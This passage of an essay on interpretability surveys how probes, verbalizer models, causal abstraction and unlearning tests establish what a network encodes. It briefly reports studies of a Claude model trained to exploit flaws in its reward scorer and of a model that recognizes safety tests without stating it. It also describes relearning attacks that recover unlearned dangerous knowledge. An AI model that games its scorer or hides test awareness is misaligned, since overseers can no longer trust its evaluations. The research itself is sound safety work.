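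It also distinguishes a trained lookup network from an untrained one. With the untrained network's activations, no probe can predict the next coin flip from the earlier ones better than chance, so encoding the 32 labels takes at least 32 bits on average. In a trained network, the last hidden layer might put all the strings labeled 1 well to one side. If the probe finds that direction after four labels and then makes no mistakes, the total is little more than 4 bits. The other 28 or so must have come from the network's weights, because the strings contain no information about the flips. Probing activations over all possible inputs can thus reveal data in the weights, even though each activation lasts for only one run.

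### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made the choice of decoder part of the definition. Let V be a class of decoders, such as all linear probes, and let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average number of bits that a decoder in V needs to encode Y when it can see X. H_V(Y) is the same quantity when it can't see X. The usable information in X about Y is

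I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible decoder, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. In the XOR example, with the four pairs of bits equally likely, the mutual information is 1 bit, but the information usable by a linear probe of the kind described above is zero. The best such probe gives every pair a probability of ½, so it needs 1 bit per answer, the same as if it couldn't see the activations. Some linear rules get three of the four pairs right, but their confident error on the fourth raises their average above 1 bit per answer.

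Suppose the next layer keeps a and b and adds a third neuron, h = max(0, a + b − 1), which is 1 only when both bits are 1. XOR is then a + b − 2h, so a linear probe can read it with arbitrarily high confidence, and the usable information rises to 1 bit. Mutual information cannot increase this way because, by the data processing inequality, nothing computed from X alone can have more information about Y than X has.

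The usable definition matches how people talk about networks and brains better than mutual information does. *Use and usability* gives the example of the retina. The retina's signals contain the identity of the object in view, but a linear decoder couldn't read it until the brain had processed them further. Under this definition, later brain areas can encode the object's identity when the retina doesn't. Decrypting a file also increases usable information if the decoders in V don't have the key.

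### Should the probe be as powerful as possible?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to the preference for simple probes. If the aim is to find out how much information the activations T have about a property Y, then any probe gives a lower bound:

I(Y;T) ≥ H(Y) − (the probe's average loss in bits).

A better probe gives a tighter bound, so they saw no reason to hold back. They recommended using the best-performing probe available, however complex.

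Pimentel and colleagues also pointed out that activations are computed from the sentence, so they can't have more information about its grammar than the sentence has. If different sentences always produce different activations, the activations have exactly as much. The quantity that the best probe estimates is then a fact about language and doesn't depend on the network. Five years later, Nikolaou and colleagues proved that this condition holds for most language models. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers who probe networks must be interested in how easy the information is to extract, and that these researchers needed to define what "easy" means.

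Voita and Titov's description lengths and Xu and colleagues' usable information are two such definitions, both from 2020. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel and others, 2020) proposed a third, which plots the accuracy of the best probe at each level of complexity. None of the three establishes which class of decoders is correct. There is some reason to treat linear probes as special, because each neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum. A linear probe can therefore read roughly what one neuron could respond to, whether or not any neuron does. Someone worried about privacy should allow much stronger decoders, because a prompt isn't private if it can be recovered in 28 seconds.

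Pimentel and colleagues are right about mutual information, so I(Y;T) is the wrong thing to measure. A result such as "layer 12 encodes grammatical number" is incomplete without the class of probes used and what the same probes could read from the raw input.

### Decoders that answer in words

A linear probe can only test for a property that someone has thought of and labeled. Recent decoders avoid this limit because they are language models. *LatentQA* describes its decoder as a more expressive probe, which takes a model's activations and answers open-ended questions about them. Patchscopes, an earlier method, inserts one activation into a model as it processes another prompt, such as an unfinished sentence about the activation's meaning, and lets the model continue the text.

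These decoders are far more powerful than the probes that Hewitt and Liang worried about. They already contain a great deal of information about the world, so they can give a correct answer that the activations didn't contain. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested how often this happens. They use "privileged information" to mean what one can learn from a model's internal states but not by prompting it.

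They began with a benchmark from earlier work that includes questions such as which currency is used in the country the text mentions. As a baseline, they gave the decoding model the text instead of activations. The table shows the average accuracy when the same model served as both target and decoder.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| *LatentQA* decoder | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
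| Text only | 64% | 68% |

The benchmark therefore can't show that a decoder has read anything beyond the text. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations of one layer, and gave only the reconstruction to an ordinary language model. The language model did at least as well as the *LatentQA* decoder on four of the six kinds of question. This result is expected if activations preserve the prompt. The *LatentQA* decoder may in effect recover the text and then answer from its own knowledge.

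To separate the two sources of knowledge, they invented people with made-up countries, foods, sports and so on, and fine-tuned the target model on their biographies. The target learned the facts, but the decoders, which had never seen them, got 0% on all six kinds of question. In another version, they used real attributes, shuffled so that they no longer fitted the stereotypes suggested by the names. The decoder's answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned.

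They then taught the decoding model a larger set of invented facts. When the activations came from a target that also knew the facts, accuracy rose to between 15% and 47%, depending on the method and the question. When the target had never learned them, accuracy was between 12% and 50%. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of these successes were probably guesses. Even so, the decoder did about as well whether or not the target knew the facts, so its accuracy doesn't show what the target knew. A linear probe scored between 18% and 38%, in the same range as the language models. Li and colleagues think its answers are more likely to have come from the activations, because a linear probe has no prior knowledge of the people.

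These results come from 8-billion-weight models and mostly question-answering tasks. Two particular decoders couldn't read the invented facts, but others might. The failure does show that a control must test for something that the target model has learned but the decoder hasn't, and that isn't in the text.

### Descriptions that must rebuild the activation

The decoder introduced by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, doesn't need questions with known answers. One copy of a language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a description z of it. A second copy, the reconstructor, sees only z and tries to rebuild h. Training adjusts both to reduce the average of

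‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a shorter account of the work, explains that nobody can check a description directly because nobody knows what the activation encodes, so a good description is defined as one that allows an accurate reconstruction. On a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means a perfect copy, the pairs scored 0.3 to 0.4 before this training, when they had only learned to work with summaries of text, and 0.6 to 0.8 after it.

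This rules out a verbalizer that ignores the activation, since a description that would suit any activation doesn't help the reconstructor, but not one that copies the prompt. A full copy would allow a perfect reconstruction in principle, because the prompt determines the activation. Descriptions are limited to about 500 tokens and many prompts were longer, so the verbalizer can't always do this, though it sometimes quotes whole sentences. The two copies of the model could also develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the useful content seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

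Many of the statements in the descriptions are false. Given a passage on Korean historical records, for instance, the verbalizer named a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The rate of false statements about the text stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. Statements were more often true if they were about general themes rather than specific details, or if they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. On average, deleting a true statement hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference wasn't consistent enough to show whether an individual statement was true. These findings cover only statements about the text, which can be checked by reading it. The statements that matter to people who audit models are about what the model is thinking, and those can't be checked this way.

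Fraser-Taliente and colleagues show in quantitative tests that descriptions improve with training, but they acknowledge that a language model with access to the full prompt would probably do well on the same tests. The results therefore don't answer the objection of Li and colleagues. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues come closer to answering it in their study of whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognizes safety tests. On 10 of 16 sets of test problems, more than 5% of transcripts had at least one description that referred to being tested, compared with 4% for ordinary coding sessions. On 7 of those 10 sets, the model never wrote that it was being tested. A careful reader might also have spotted the tests from the text alone. But the researchers then derived a vector from prompts announcing a test and added it to the activations. References to testing became more common in all six sets they tried, even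 though the test problems were unchanged, and less common when they subtracted the vector. The model's responses could have changed as well, but this is better evidence that the verbalizer responds to the activations and not only to the prompt.

The decoder's own knowledge is also a problem in another of their experiments. They audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers. The model had learned about the flaws from documents describing a fictitious Oxford study. The verbalizer's training text didn't include these documents, but its descriptions sometimes named the study. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the audited model, so it had the study in its own weights. An auditor may not care which copy supplied the name, because both have the same source, but a claim about what a particular activation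 encodes depends on it.

Some newer tools go back to a simpler decoder. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It lists the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given point. To do this, it averages Jacobians over many positions in text. A Jacobian is a table of how much each later value changes when an activation changes slightly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a variant, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. It first sorts the activations into clusters and mostly discards those that give poor readings. The result is still one linear map per layer, which leaves far less room for outside knowledge than a language model does when used as a decoder. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the J++ lens finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than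 the earlier lens, but they call this result preliminary.

Demand for tools that read activations is growing because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this trend as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how networks work. In Lindsey's view, the trend also makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy these tools.

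## Encoding as information the network uses

A linear probe can find a property that does not affect a network's answer. Suppose a network has learned the first-bit task, and its hidden layer has five neurons that each copy a different input bit. A probe can read the third bit from this layer without error. But the output depends only on the first neuron, so changing the third neuron's value would not change the answer. If encoding means that a linear decoder can read a property, the layer encodes the third bit. Under a stricter definition, a layer encodes only the information the network uses, which here is the first bit.

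Language models also carry information that they don't need. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) studied models trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The models could learn to encode linguistic properties that the task didn't require, in considerable part because of pretrained word embeddings, the vectors that represent words before a model learns its task. A probe's success may therefore reveal little about what the task taught the model. According to the survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021), researchers often take a good probe score to mean that the activations are of high quality, or that one could read or extract information from them. None of these implies that the network uses the information.

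### Removing a property

The obvious test for use is to remove the information and see whether the network does worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this for BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. Their method works roughly as follows:

1. Train a linear probe for a property, such as the part of speech of each word.
2. Remove the part of each activation vector that lies along the probe's direction. If the probe's weights are w, the vector h becomes h − ((w·h)/(w·w))w. With w = (1, −1, 0), for example, (3, 1, 2) becomes (2, 2, 2), and the probe's weighted sum is now 0.
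3. Train another probe on the altered vectors and remove its direction too, until no linear probe does better than guessing.
4. Run the rest of the model on the altered vectors and measure how much worse its predictions are.

Removing any set of directions may harm a model, so "Amnesic Probing" compared removing the directions a probe used to read a property with removing the same number of random directions. It found that how well a probe could read a property was not correlated with how much the model's performance depended on that property.

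This method removes only what linear probes can read. If a layer holds two bits whose XOR matters to the output, no linear probe can read the XOR, so the procedure would stop before removing anything. The next layer could still compute the XOR and use it. A model that performs just as well after the removal may therefore still be using the property in a form that linear probes can't read.

A model may use a property at some words in a sentence but not at others, even when the property can be read from its activations at every word. In "The man with the children waves", the verb is singular because its subject, "man", is singular. Probes can read whether the subject is singular or plural from BERT's activations at every word of such sentences. Hanna, Zamparelli and Mareček (2023), in *The Functional Relevance of Probed Information*, intervened on those activations and found that BERT used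 the information only at the subject and at the words that agree with it. The probing metrics then in use didn't distinguish these words from the rest.

### Three criteria for representation

Philosophers have long argued about what makes an internal state a representation of something, and most of their accounts require more than a correlation. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned some widely accepted conditions into tests for language models. Let S be a system that performs a task D, which is a set of inputs with a measure of how good each output is. Let h(D) be the activation vectors that one part of the system produces for those inputs. They represent a property Z if they meet three criteria:

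- *Information.* The activations h(D) bear information about Z.
- *Use.* S uses that information to perform D.
- *Misrepresentation.* It is possible, at least in principle, for the activation vector of some input in D to misrepresent Z.

At words that aren't the subject and don't agree with it, BERT's activations meet the first criterion for representing the subject's number but fail the second. So they don't represent it, at least for the task of choosing the verb.

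To test whether a model has information about Z, a researcher checks whether a probe can predict Z accurately on new inputs. To test whether the model uses that information, the researcher applies a stricter version of amnesic probing, altering an activation vector so that every successful probe for Z becomes less certain, while probes for all other properties give almost the same predictions as before. The model uses the information if its output then gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing the information about number changes this to 50% each, the model was using it. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its predictions may be worse, but it still has the information that the subject is singular.

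The test requires an intervention to leave other properties intact because the same activations carry many properties at once. If an intervention meant to remove grammatical number also disrupts the model's analysis of the sentence's syntax, a wrong verb doesn't show that the model was using number. No researcher can check every other property, so Harding treats the test as an ideal that experiments approximate.

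Misrepresentation is meant to explain a system's errors. Harding imagines that BERT, trained to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical. One explanation is that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, one would alter the activations until the probes classify the word as a noun, again leaving other properties unchanged. If BERT then gave the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the original activations had misrepresented the word.

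These tests still face the problem of choosing a decoder. They refer to "every successful probe" because nobody knows how the later layers read the activations, so the probes stand in for the possible ways of reading them. But if any program counts as a probe, almost no intervention could make all of them less certain. Harding suggests allowing only linear probes, or only the smallest probes that succeed, but considers both restrictions provisional.

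### Looser and stricter accounts

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) keeps information and use from this account but drops two other parts. On Yetman's view, a system's internal state represents a feature if the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in the circumstances wouldn't disrupt it.

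Yetman first drops the reference to a particular task. Someone with a map of Toronto can find the way between any two points in the city, so it would be odd to say that the map represents the streets only for the trip from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. Without that reference, a claim of representation is more useful but harder to establish, since any experiment covers only some tasks.

The second is misrepresentation. A driver who keeps to the highways can do well with a map that is wrong about all the other streets, and a driver who misreads an accurate map can get lost. Yetman concludes that whether a representation is correct does not by itself explain success or failure. That seems right, but it counts more against Harding's reason for the criterion than against the criterion itself, which requires only that error be possible. Both maps meet that requirement, since either could be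 wrong about a street. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which asks when a model's internal state counts as a belief, also does without the criterion. It requires accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and considers misrepresentation redundant for its purposes.

Baker and colleagues sort such accounts into three levels rather than choosing between them. At the first level, a representation is a state that carries information. At the second, it is a state that carries useful information in a usable format, and at the third, it is a state that the system uses. Measuring mutual information belongs to the first level, linear probing to the second, and intervening on activations to the third.

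They say that each level suits different projects and that the third is not more correct than the others. Engineers who want to control a robotic arm with brain signals need signals they can decode, whether or not the brain uses them in behaviour. Someone explaining how the brain recognizes faces needs the third level. Activity in one region, the fusiform face area, correlates with seeing faces, but that isn't enough to show that the brain uses this activity to recognize them. There is stronger evidence, because stimulating the region makes people see something like a face, and damage to it impairs face recognition specifically. But evidence that the brain uses a state doesn't always show what the state represents. Researchers have known for decades which neurons in a frog trigger its attempts to catch prey, and they still debate what those neurons represent.

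Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, sets a stricter standard than any of these. Wu first describes covariation, as when smoke carries information about fire, and then statistical encoding, which compresses the regularities in a body of data, as a network's weights and activations do. Wu argues that both fall short of what most theories of the mind try to explain, which Wu calls content-manipulable representation. A state of this kind must be about something in particular, and the system must respond to what the state is about, not only to its position in a statistical space. The state must also be capable of being wrong, and the error must count as a failure within the system's own organization, not merely in an observer's judgment.

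By this standard, making a statistical encoding more complex never turns it into a representation. Harding's tests wouldn't be enough either, since the researcher supplies the labels that determine whether an activation is wrong. Wu doesn't deny that weights and activations are representations in a weaker sense. That sense is enough for most questions about stored data, since a network can store a table of coin flips without being about anything.

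### Swapping values between two runs

Removing a property can show that a network needs it. A more demanding test is to change the property's value and check that the network's output changes exactly as it should. Researchers use this test to argue that a network runs a particular algorithm, which they then call a causal abstraction of the network.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this idea with a task that psychologists give to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. For two circles and two stars, the answer is yes. For a circle with a star and a square with a moon, it is also yes, because neither pair matches. For two circles and a star with a moon, it is no.

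Let each object be 0 or 1, so that the input is (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄). Their example network has a first layer of four neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃).

The sum p = h₁ + h₂ is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, and q = h₃ + h₄ does the same for the second pair. The remaining layers compute max(0, |p − q| − 0.99(p + q)), which is 0.01 ("no") if exactly one pair matches and 0 ("yes") otherwise.

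The hypothesis is that the network runs an algorithm with two intermediate variables. B₁ records whether the first pair matches, B₂ records whether the second does, and the answer is yes if B₁ and B₂ are equal. To test it, a researcher does the following:

1. Choose a variable of the algorithm, here B₁.
2. Choose the activations that might hold it, here h₁ and h₂, which are equal when the first pair matches.
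3. Run the network on two inputs and record the activations.
4. Run it on the first input again, but replace h₁ and h₂ with their values from the second.
5. Check whether the answer is the one the algorithm would give if B₁ came from the second input and everything else from the first.

| Run | Input | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 (no) |
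| Second input | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.01 (no) |
| First input with h₁, h₂ from the second | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 (yes) |

In the last run, B₁ comes from one matching pair and B₂ from another, so the algorithm outputs yes. The network also outputs yes, although it output no for both original inputs. The 16 possible inputs give 256 ways to choose the two runs, and this network passes the test for all of them. For networks that don't match the algorithm perfectly, researchers report the percentage of swaps that give the predicted output.

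Trained networks seldom keep each variable in its own neurons. Suppose a layer has two activations, a = p + q and b = p − q. In the two runs above, (p, q) is (1, 0) and then (0, 1), so (a, b) is (1, 1) and then (1, −1). Swapping a changes nothing, but swapping b changes both p and q. To change only p, we have to convert the activations to p = (a + b)/2 and q = (a − b)/2, replace p with 0, and convert back, which gives (a, b) = (0, 0). A method called distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to learn this kind of conversion, adjusting it until the swaps produce the algorithm's answers. Geiger and colleagues report that earlier work had found no suitable groups of neurons in a network trained on the equality task, but that rotating the activations was enough to reveal the algorithm.

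They argue that the variables of such an algorithm can meet all three of Harding's criteria, and that the corresponding activations inherit their content. In the example, h₁ and h₂ carry information about whether the first pair matches. The network uses that information, since replacing h₁ and h₂ changes the answer as predicted. They can also misrepresent whether the pair matches. In the last row of the table, they have the values for a matching pair when the actual pair is 1 and 0, so the network gives the wrong answer.

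Misrepresentation is harder to identify when nobody has intervened. Suppose a network wrongly treats one particular pair of different objects as a match. We can say that it runs the equality algorithm and misrepresents that pair. But we can also write a second algorithm that includes the exception. This algorithm fits the network perfectly, so under it the network misrepresents nothing. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that talk of misrepresentation depends on sometimes preferring an algorithm that fits less well, perhaps because it is simpler or because the larger system treats the exception as a mistake to correct.

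### A match for any algorithm

The translation step also makes the method vulnerable, as another of their examples shows. A circuit for the equality task has two intermediate values. D₁ is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 if not. D₂ is the final answer, which the circuit computes from all four inputs in a single step, and the output copies D₂. Nothing depends on D₁, so a removal test would show that the circuit doesn't use it.

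We can now translate the two values by letting B₁ = D₁ and letting B₂ be 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. B₂ then records whether the second pair matches. For the input (1, 0, 1, 1), D₁ and D₂ are both 0, so B₁ is 0 and B₂ is 1. If we replace B₁ with 1, keep B₂ and translate back, D₁ becomes 1 and D₂ must too. The output changes from no to yes, as the two-step algorithm predicts. The circuit passes every such test, but only because the translation rewrites the answer whenever we change B₁.

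This can happen in general, by the theorem of Sutter and colleagues that an unrestricted translation can match almost any network to any algorithm. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs give different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
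- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions matter most. Because each input produces distinct activations, the translation can in effect identify the input, compute the value of the algorithm's variable, and store that value in one coordinate and the remaining information in the others. After a swap, the translation back can produce activations that the later layers will turn into the required answer. Chalmers used much the same trick with his rock that has a dial and a record of its past inputs.

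This proves only that a translation exists, and one that relies on complete knowledge of the network might be impossible to learn from examples. To test whether translations could be learned, the researchers trained small networks on a version of the equality task in which each object is a list of four numbers. With linear translations, the match to the two-step algorithm was much worse in the third layer than in the earlier layers, which suggests that the variables are easier to find early in the network. With non-linear translations, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent advantage of the early layers disappeared. The most complex translation scored over 80% on a network with random weights.

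They had less success with an algorithm that copies one object and then computes the answer in one step. Its score stayed near 50% for every kind of translation they tried, and further experiments suggested that their non-linear translations weren't powerful enough for it.

The language-model experiments used sentences like the one about John and Mary. The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names and then picks the recipient. Pythia models with 31 million and 70 million weights never learned to complete such sentences, yet non-linear translations could match the algorithm to them too. A model with 410 million weights began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. Non-linear translations could match the algorithm to this model even when its weights were random, but linear ones came close to a perfect match only at the end of training, and their scores roughly followed the model's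 accuracy.

That last result makes linear translations look more trustworthy, since they find the algorithm at about the time the model acquires the ability. Sutter and colleagues find this argument appealing but say they can't make it rigorous. Linear translations also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may learn part of the task. The researchers compare this to the dispute over how powerful a probe should be. Intervening on a network was supposed to settle that dispute, but the swap test itself needs a decoder to translate into the algorithm's variables.

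### Whether the match predicts anything

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but still count an unrestricted match as a legitimate, if minimal, way for a network to implement an algorithm. The match gives control, because anyone with the translation can set a variable and get the answer the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every such match explains the network's behaviour. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do with inputs that weren't used to find the match. If a child passes the equality test with shapes and faces because she compares the pairs, she should also pass it with arrows pointing up and down. A translation fitted only to the shapes and faces would give no reason to expect this.

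They also write that Sutter's team found the required translations strikingly difficult to learn. That is true only of the algorithm that copies one object. For the others, the team could learn near-perfect translations even where the network couldn't do the task.

One of Sutter's own experiments supports the emphasis on prediction. The learned translation failed when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences, much as the XOR pad failed when the data changed. But translations worked on new sentences with familiar names, even for models with random weights. Success on new inputs is therefore weak evidence unless they differ from the old ones in a relevant way. Geiger and colleagues cite a more demanding case, in which variables found with linear translations helped to predict how a model would handle changed versions of a task. For instance, a model that can tell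 whether a price in dollars lies between two numbers might be given the same question in Turkish lira.

Allowing only linear translations would keep the theorem from applying, but it could also miss information that a network uses. For example, researchers trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position as a magnitude, which no linear translation can separate. Geiger and colleagues know of no variable in a pretrained large language model that requires a non-linear translation, though this may be partly because most researchers have looked only for linear ones. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear translations to anyone with reason to expect linear encoding. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a better match.

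## How the definitions judge the hard cases

Some definitions of encoding can't distinguish functionally equivalent networks. The bit counts of Morris and colleagues use only the probabilities a model assigns to text, and the prompt-based tests use only what the model outputs. (The search for short prompts uses gradients, but only to find the prompts.) The other definitions depend on the weights or activations, so they can give different results for networks that behave identically.

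Two tests of a model's outputs can also disagree. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a model learned facts one after another from repeated statements of each. By the end, it could no longer answer any of the test questions about some of the earlier facts, but statements of those facts had kept about 69% of the log-probability they gained when the model learned them. The model therefore still held much of the information by a bit count, even though the questions detected none.

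### Three constructed cases

We can apply each definition to three cases:

- *A file in disconnected neurons.* The network has learned the first-bit task, and extra neurons with outgoing weights of 0 hold a file of coin flips.
- *A negated table.* The network returns T′, and we want to know whether it encodes T.
- *A table stored twice.* Two copies of a trained lookup network run side by side, and the output is the average of their answers.

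| Definition | Do outputs alone decide? | File in disconnected neurons | T, in a network that returns T′ | Table stored twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program length saved by having the weights | No | Nearly the whole file | 32 bits | 32 bits |
| Bits measured from the model's probabilities | Yes | None | None | 32 bits |
| Prompted extraction | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Weights that can't vary freely | No | None | 32 dimensions, for T and T′ alike | 32 dimensions |
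| Reconstruction from the stationarity condition | No | No | Yes, with every label flipped | Yes |
| Linear probe of the activations | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tests of use | No | No | Yes | Neither copy, if tested one at a time |

The first row ignores the length of the short programs involved, which would matter for a table of only 32 bits.

The file gets opposite verdicts in the first and fourth rows. A short program can read it from the weights, but the loss doesn't depend on it, so random noise could erase it without making the network worse. (The outgoing weights may have to stay at 0, which can add to the free-variation count regardless of what the file contains.) The first row's verdict is the relevant one for someone worried about a secret leaving a company inside a model, while the fourth row's is more useful for finding out what the network has to keep to do its task.

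Reconstruction misses the file for a different reason. Under the stationarity condition, a neuron with an outgoing weight of 0 should have incoming weights of 0 too, so no set of training examples can account for the file.

The definitions that depend on outputs handle the negated table badly. The network gives every correct label in T the lowest possible probability, so the bit count is zero, the same as for a network that has learned nothing. The count is zero only because the decoder uses the network's answers as they are. We could fix this by also allowing a code based on the flipped answers, which would add a bit or two to specify which code is in use.

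The free-variation count raises a different problem in this case. Hebbar groups each setting of the weights, whether or not it is a solution, with all the settings that behave identically on the training inputs. Flipping a network's outputs doesn't change the dimension of its set. The count therefore measures how much the network's behaviour constrains its weights, but doesn't identify the data responsible.

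For the table stored twice, the count is 32 dimensions. An error in one copy can cancel an error in the other, so the 32 labels still impose only 32 constraints. Suppose we read any output above ¼ as a 1. Setting all of one copy's weights to zero halves the output, but every answer stays correct. A researcher who tested for use by removing the copies one at a time would wrongly conclude that the network used neither, although removing both would destroy the table.

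### Retraining models that have forgotten

Trained networks can also hold data that their outputs don't reveal. The best evidence comes from unlearning, in which developers alter a trained model to remove particular knowledge, such as how to make a weapon.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by what would have happened if the data had been different. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Unlearning has removed this fact only if, apart from chance, the final weights would have been the same had the year been 1949. The mutual information between the weights and the answer is then zero. Nobody can measure this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger tested whether they could bring forgotten facts back:

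1. They collected 785 facts and divided them at random into 628 for retraining and 157 for testing.
2. They applied an unlearning method to all 785.
3. They retrained the model on the 628.
4. They tested it on the other 157, using multiple-choice questions with four options.

The facts have to be independent of one another. Otherwise, the model might work out the test facts from the ones it had just relearned, and a good score would show only that it had learned something new. For example, knowing the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain doesn't help with the year Pac-Man came out. Deeb and Roger therefore cut a benchmark of 3,260 questions on dangerous biology and cybersecurity to 785 by removing any that seemed to overlap.

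Retraining is the decoder here. It takes the weights and 628 facts and returns other facts, which it can't have supplied itself. It can still help the model answer, because it may reverse whatever general change kept the model from stating facts of that kind.

Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, keeping the unlearning mild enough to leave the model's other abilities nearly intact. For facts from the model's original training, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. This ratio is different from the share of lost accuracy that retraining restored. For example, if the original model scored 80%, a ratio of 88% would mean a score of about 70%. If unlearning had first cut the score to 30%, retraining would have restored about four fifths of the loss. A model that had lost all the facts would still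 score 25% by guessing, for a ratio of 31%.

For random birth years that Deeb and Roger had taught the model themselves, however, the ratio was below 35% with two of the three methods, which is not far above guessing. An early version of the paper had reported successful recovery here too, but some names in the dataset appeared more than once with different birth years, and correcting this changed the result. A model that had never seen any of the birth years scored at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so the facts used for retraining were little help in guessing the others.

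A low score after retraining doesn't prove that the data is gone. To check whether the test could detect well-hidden data, Deeb and Roger built a case where they knew the data remained. They trained the first half of a model's layers on the birth years, reaching 98% accuracy, and then did the unlearning by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten birth years fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. But they acknowledge that if a model stored each fact in a different place, retraining on some facts might not recover the rest.

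Newer methods do better on this test. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated it on Llama 3.1 8B, which originally answered 64.0% of the biology questions correctly. One existing method cut this to 29.9%, but retraining raised it to 58.8%. With two refinements, the method cut accuracy to 22.8%, and retraining raised it only to 26.4%, about the level of guessing. Xiao and colleagues explain that unlearning mostly changes the directions in which activations vary most, and that retraining easily reverses those changes. One of the refinements targets the other directions instead.

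The refined method either removed the facts or hid them from this decoder. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) gives some reason for caution. It tested how several unlearning methods, including a new one, held up under retraining, starting from about 40% accuracy in each case. With enough retraining, accuracy rose for all of them, and the new method only delayed the rise. However, the retraining text came from the same field as the test questions, so some of the rise may have been new learning.

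### Copying the outputs into a new network

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues compared networks with nearly the same outputs but different training histories. They trained a small language model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and another of the same design on English only. They then trained the bilingual model and a randomly initialized model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages. Both ended up matching those probabilities almost perfectly.

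Next, Lee and colleagues trained the teacher and both students on Korean for 500 steps. This came to about 8 million tokens, less than 1% of the Korean in the bilingual model's original training. They tried ten learning rates and compared the best result for each network at each point. The student that had once known Korean relearned it much faster than the others, while the student that had started from random weights learned it at about the same speed as the teacher. An experiment with multiplication and division in place of Korean had a similar result. (The paper plots the learning curves but doesn't give a single figure for the difference in speed.)

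An output-based definition has to treat the two students almost alike, although one clearly kept something from its Korean training. The counterexample is inexact because the students' outputs matched closely but not perfectly, and only on the kinds of text used for copying.

Developers rarely have a teacher that never saw the unwanted data, so Lee and colleagues also used teachers that had gone through ordinary unlearning. One unlearning method cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to 1%, but also lowered accuracy on addition and subtraction from 88% to 80%. The unlearned model soon regained the lost skill when retrained. A new network trained to copy the unlearned model's outputs regained it much more slowly, at a rate closer to that of a model trained without multiplication or division.

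Training a new network takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues partly randomized the unlearned model's weights and then trained it to reproduce its own earlier outputs. At the method's strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on filtered data, and took 60% to 80% of the computation. The method worked less well on a larger model, Gemma 2 2B, which lost almost 5% on a test of general knowledge.

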